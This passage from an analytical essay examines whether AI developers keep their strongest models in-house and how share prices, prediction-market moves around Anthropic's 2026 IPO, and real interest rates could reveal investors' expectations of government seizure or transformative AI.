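The most direct evidence of withholding would be a growing gap between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one it sells. Nobody seems to have published measurements of that gap. Altman's remark that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese model doesn't show how large it is, since OpenAI's public models were ahead of the Chinese ones too.

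The nearest available figures compare a restricted model with a public one. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 per cent, according to Dataconomy. Opus 4.8 handled the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, so an ordinary customer was 38 points behind an approved one. For ordinary programming, the same customer could use Fable 5, which scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8.

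These scores show that Anthropic held back a particular ability from most customers, but not whether it had a better model that only its employees could use.

Measuring the gap between a developer's best internal model and the best model it sells only once wouldn't be enough. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months and always sells it one month later. For two months out of three, its best internal model is also on sale, so a test during that time would find no gap. A better measure would be how long the company used each model internally before customers could buy it.

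How far that delay sets customers back depends on the pace of research. If AI makes a developer's research ten times faster, a one-month delay leaves customers behind by what used to be ten months of progress. The gap between the developer's tools and its customers' could therefore grow much wider during an intelligence explosion, even if the release schedule stayed the same.

Evaluators working inside the companies could collect the dates and scores. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as accepting such evaluators. The data would help outsiders only if the company let the evaluators publish it, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in October.

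### How the risk of seizure affects a share price

The outcomes also differ in whose shares should do well. Competition would leave developers with modest profits and benefit the businesses that use AI. If one developer pulled far ahead, its shares should rise and its rivals' should fall. If a developer kept its best model in-house, its shares might rise while its sales fell, provided investors knew what it was earning from the model. If investors were sure that the government would soon seize a developer, its shares would be worth about as much as the compensation they expected.

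Share prices might therefore reveal how likely investors think a seizure is. A simple formula for the value of a company is

V = π / (r − g + h(1 − c)),

where π is yearly profit, r is the discount rate (the yearly return investors demand), g is the yearly growth of profit, h is the yearly chance of seizure and c is the share of the company's value that the government would pay in compensation.

Investors want a return of rV a year. They get the profit π and growth worth gV, but lose an average of h(1 − c)V a year to seizure. Setting rV equal to π + gV − h(1 − c)V and solving for V gives the formula.

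Suppose a developer makes $50 billion a year, investors demand 10 per cent and profit grows by 5 per cent a year.

| Yearly chance of seizure | Share of value compensated | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,000 billion |
| 5% | None | $500 billion |
| 5% | Half | $667 billion |
| 5% | All | $1,000 billion |

A 5 per cent yearly risk of seizure halves the value of the developer's shares if the government pays nothing, because the risk continues every year. Over ten years it adds up to a 40 per cent chance.

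### Why share prices are a poor guide

The last row of the table shows why share prices are an unreliable way to predict what will happen to customers. If investors expect full compensation, even a very likely seizure has no effect on the share price, but customers could still lose the model with no right to compensation.

An observer also can't separate the chance of seizure from the expected compensation by looking at the share price. A 10 per cent yearly chance of seizure with half the value compensated lowers the price as much as a 5 per cent chance with no compensation. The price also depends on expected growth. If investors expected profit to grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 5, the company would be worth $1,000 billion despite a 5 per cent yearly risk of uncompensated seizure. Reasonable people disagree about a young AI company's growth rate by much more than five percentage points.

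Compensation is especially hard to predict for Anthropic. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, first imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. A government could take all the shares for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still control the company. Control of Anthropic might be even cheaper, because the founders' special share and the share held by its trust carry effective control but no claim on profits. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just those two shares and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to sell stock.

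Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares in that case, so c in the formula would have to include the shares' remaining value. They might lose little if the government kept selling Claude at a profit, but they could lose nearly everything if it stopped sales. Their claim for compensation might then be weak, partly because Anthropic's directors are already allowed to put its public purpose ahead of profit. Porcaro admits that a court might be sceptical of such an unusual seizure, that shareholders would sue and that engineers could leave.

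The formula also assumes that seizure is equally likely every year, but a government would be most tempted to seize a company that had built something extraordinary. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a developer ends up worth $1 trillion and a 10 per cent chance that it builds superintelligence and is worth $20 trillion. Its expected value is $2.9 trillion. If the government would seize it only after it built superintelligence, and would pay $2 trillion in compensation, the expected value falls to $1.1 trillion. Investors would also pay $1.1 trillion if they expected no seizure and gave superintelligence only about a 0.5 per cent chance, so an outsider couldn't tell from the price which they believed.

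A falling share price might cause a takeover. Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if markets reject them, and a company with worthless shares is cheap to buy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutions would hold something close to an index of the big AI companies, so many large investors may not be judging the risk to any one developer.

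### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors that AI would "transform every sector of the global economy" more than industrialisation did, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). By that description, its shareholders are buying part of a company that expects to build transformative AI. The filing also describes risks over about 90 pages, many involving the government.

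Anthropic said in its prospectus that it might lose material revenue because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it, and that officials could again impose measures like the June export controls (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Customers might delay buying Claude, choose another product or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). These losses could occur even if Anthropic won in court.

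Anthropic also warned that government bodies might single it out for its views on AI safety, through investigations, licensing restrictions or action against its employees' visas (Rahman 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc 2026) adds a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for testing models before release, and possible competition cases over Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic nevertheless expects to continue its political advocacy.

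Most of these risks would leave the company in private hands but make its models harder to sell. This matches the outcome of private sale under state permission. Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks, while Porcaro thinks the filing may have left out the risk that the government would seize control cheaply.

Investors can't estimate h from these risk disclosures. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and they usually don't give probabilities. A longer list may reflect a more cautious company rather than greater risk.

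### What investors did

Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Those investors already knew that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, but not that the Commerce Department would force its two best models off the market on 12 June.

Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded then, so the quickest reaction came on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where people could bet on the company's value without owning shares. The Anthropic contract fell by about 3.7 per cent, according to CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026). Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* gives the new price as about $1,627, compared with more than $1,800 in the days after Fable 5 went on sale.

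A sudden change like this is more useful than the price for estimating the risk of seizure, because expected growth and the discount rate probably didn't change much overnight. With the formula's earlier numbers, a 3.7 per cent fall would mean that traders had raised their estimate of the yearly chance of uncompensated seizure by about 0.2 percentage points. The increase may have been smaller, since traders would also have expected Anthropic to lose sales while its best models were unavailable.

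But only $8.6 million in bets was outstanding on the contract, less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's valuation, so a few traders could have moved the price. The company's slower third-quarter growth had about the same effect in October, when Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that its value had fallen by around 4 per cent.

Analysts disagreed more about what would happen next than about the risk of government intervention. Four days after the order, Roytburg asked whether Anthropic's near-$1 trillion valuation fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product. Linthicum thought investors should have expected the government to intervene in a technology this powerful. He predicted that Anthropic and the government would reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The controls lasted 18 days, and in October Anthropic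 still described their return only as a risk.

The analysts also doubted that Amazon would protect Anthropic, despite being one of its biggest investors. Amazon had invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more, yet a report by its own researchers set off the June dispute. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group, a technology research firm, argued that Amazon was falling behind in building frontier models and so had little to fear from a setback to the leading developer. Some news reports suggested a more favorable explanation, that Amazon had taken its findings to Anthropic before taking them to the White House.

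By November, investors were willing to pay far more than in May. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, briefly raising the valuation to more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

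Investors would be unlikely to pay these prices if they believed the government would soon seize Anthropic and pay little for it. At the earlier discount rate and growth, a company must earn $75 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion if there is no risk of seizure, and $150 billion if there is a 5 per cent yearly risk of seizure without compensation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, so its investors must be counting on much larger profits later. They could still expect the government to approve customers or delay releases, as long as the company remained profitable.

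### Interest rates as a test of transformative AI

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024) that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, can indicate whether investors expect transformative AI, regardless of who would profit from it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either belief should raise real rates, because borrowers have to offer more to attract savings.

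In a simple version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + γg + δ.

Here ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, g is the expected yearly growth in what they consume, γ is how strongly they want to keep their consumption even over time, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1, growth is 2 per cent and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 per cent. Expected growth of 10 per cent would raise it to 11 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2 per cent, would raise it to 8 per cent.

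Using surveys from many countries, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that higher expected growth leads to higher long-term real interest rates. They therefore recommend watching these rates for signs that investors expect transformative AI. However, expecting extinction would also raise rates, so a rise wouldn't show which of the two investors expected. Heavy government borrowing could also raise rates without any change in expectations about AI.

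The test doesn't depend on who owns the developer, because it concerns the whole economy's growth and survival, not one company's profits. Suppose the government seized OpenAI without compensation and used its models to make everyone's income grow by 10 per cent a year. OpenAI's shareholders would lose their investment, but people would have as much reason to save less as they would if OpenAI had sold the models. Ownership would matter indirectly if a developer or a government kept nearly all the gains, since people who expected no extra income would go on saving as before.

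Higher interest rates would also make share prices harder to interpret. In the valuation formula, raising the discount rate from 10 to 15 per cent cuts the developer's value from $1,000 billion to $500 billion, just as a 5 per cent risk of uncompensated seizure does. If developers' shares fell while long-term real rates rose, investors might be discounting future profits more heavily rather than fearing seizure. A fall in one developer's shares while rates and other companies' shares held steady would be more consistent with a risk of seizure, although a strong new competitor could have the same effect.
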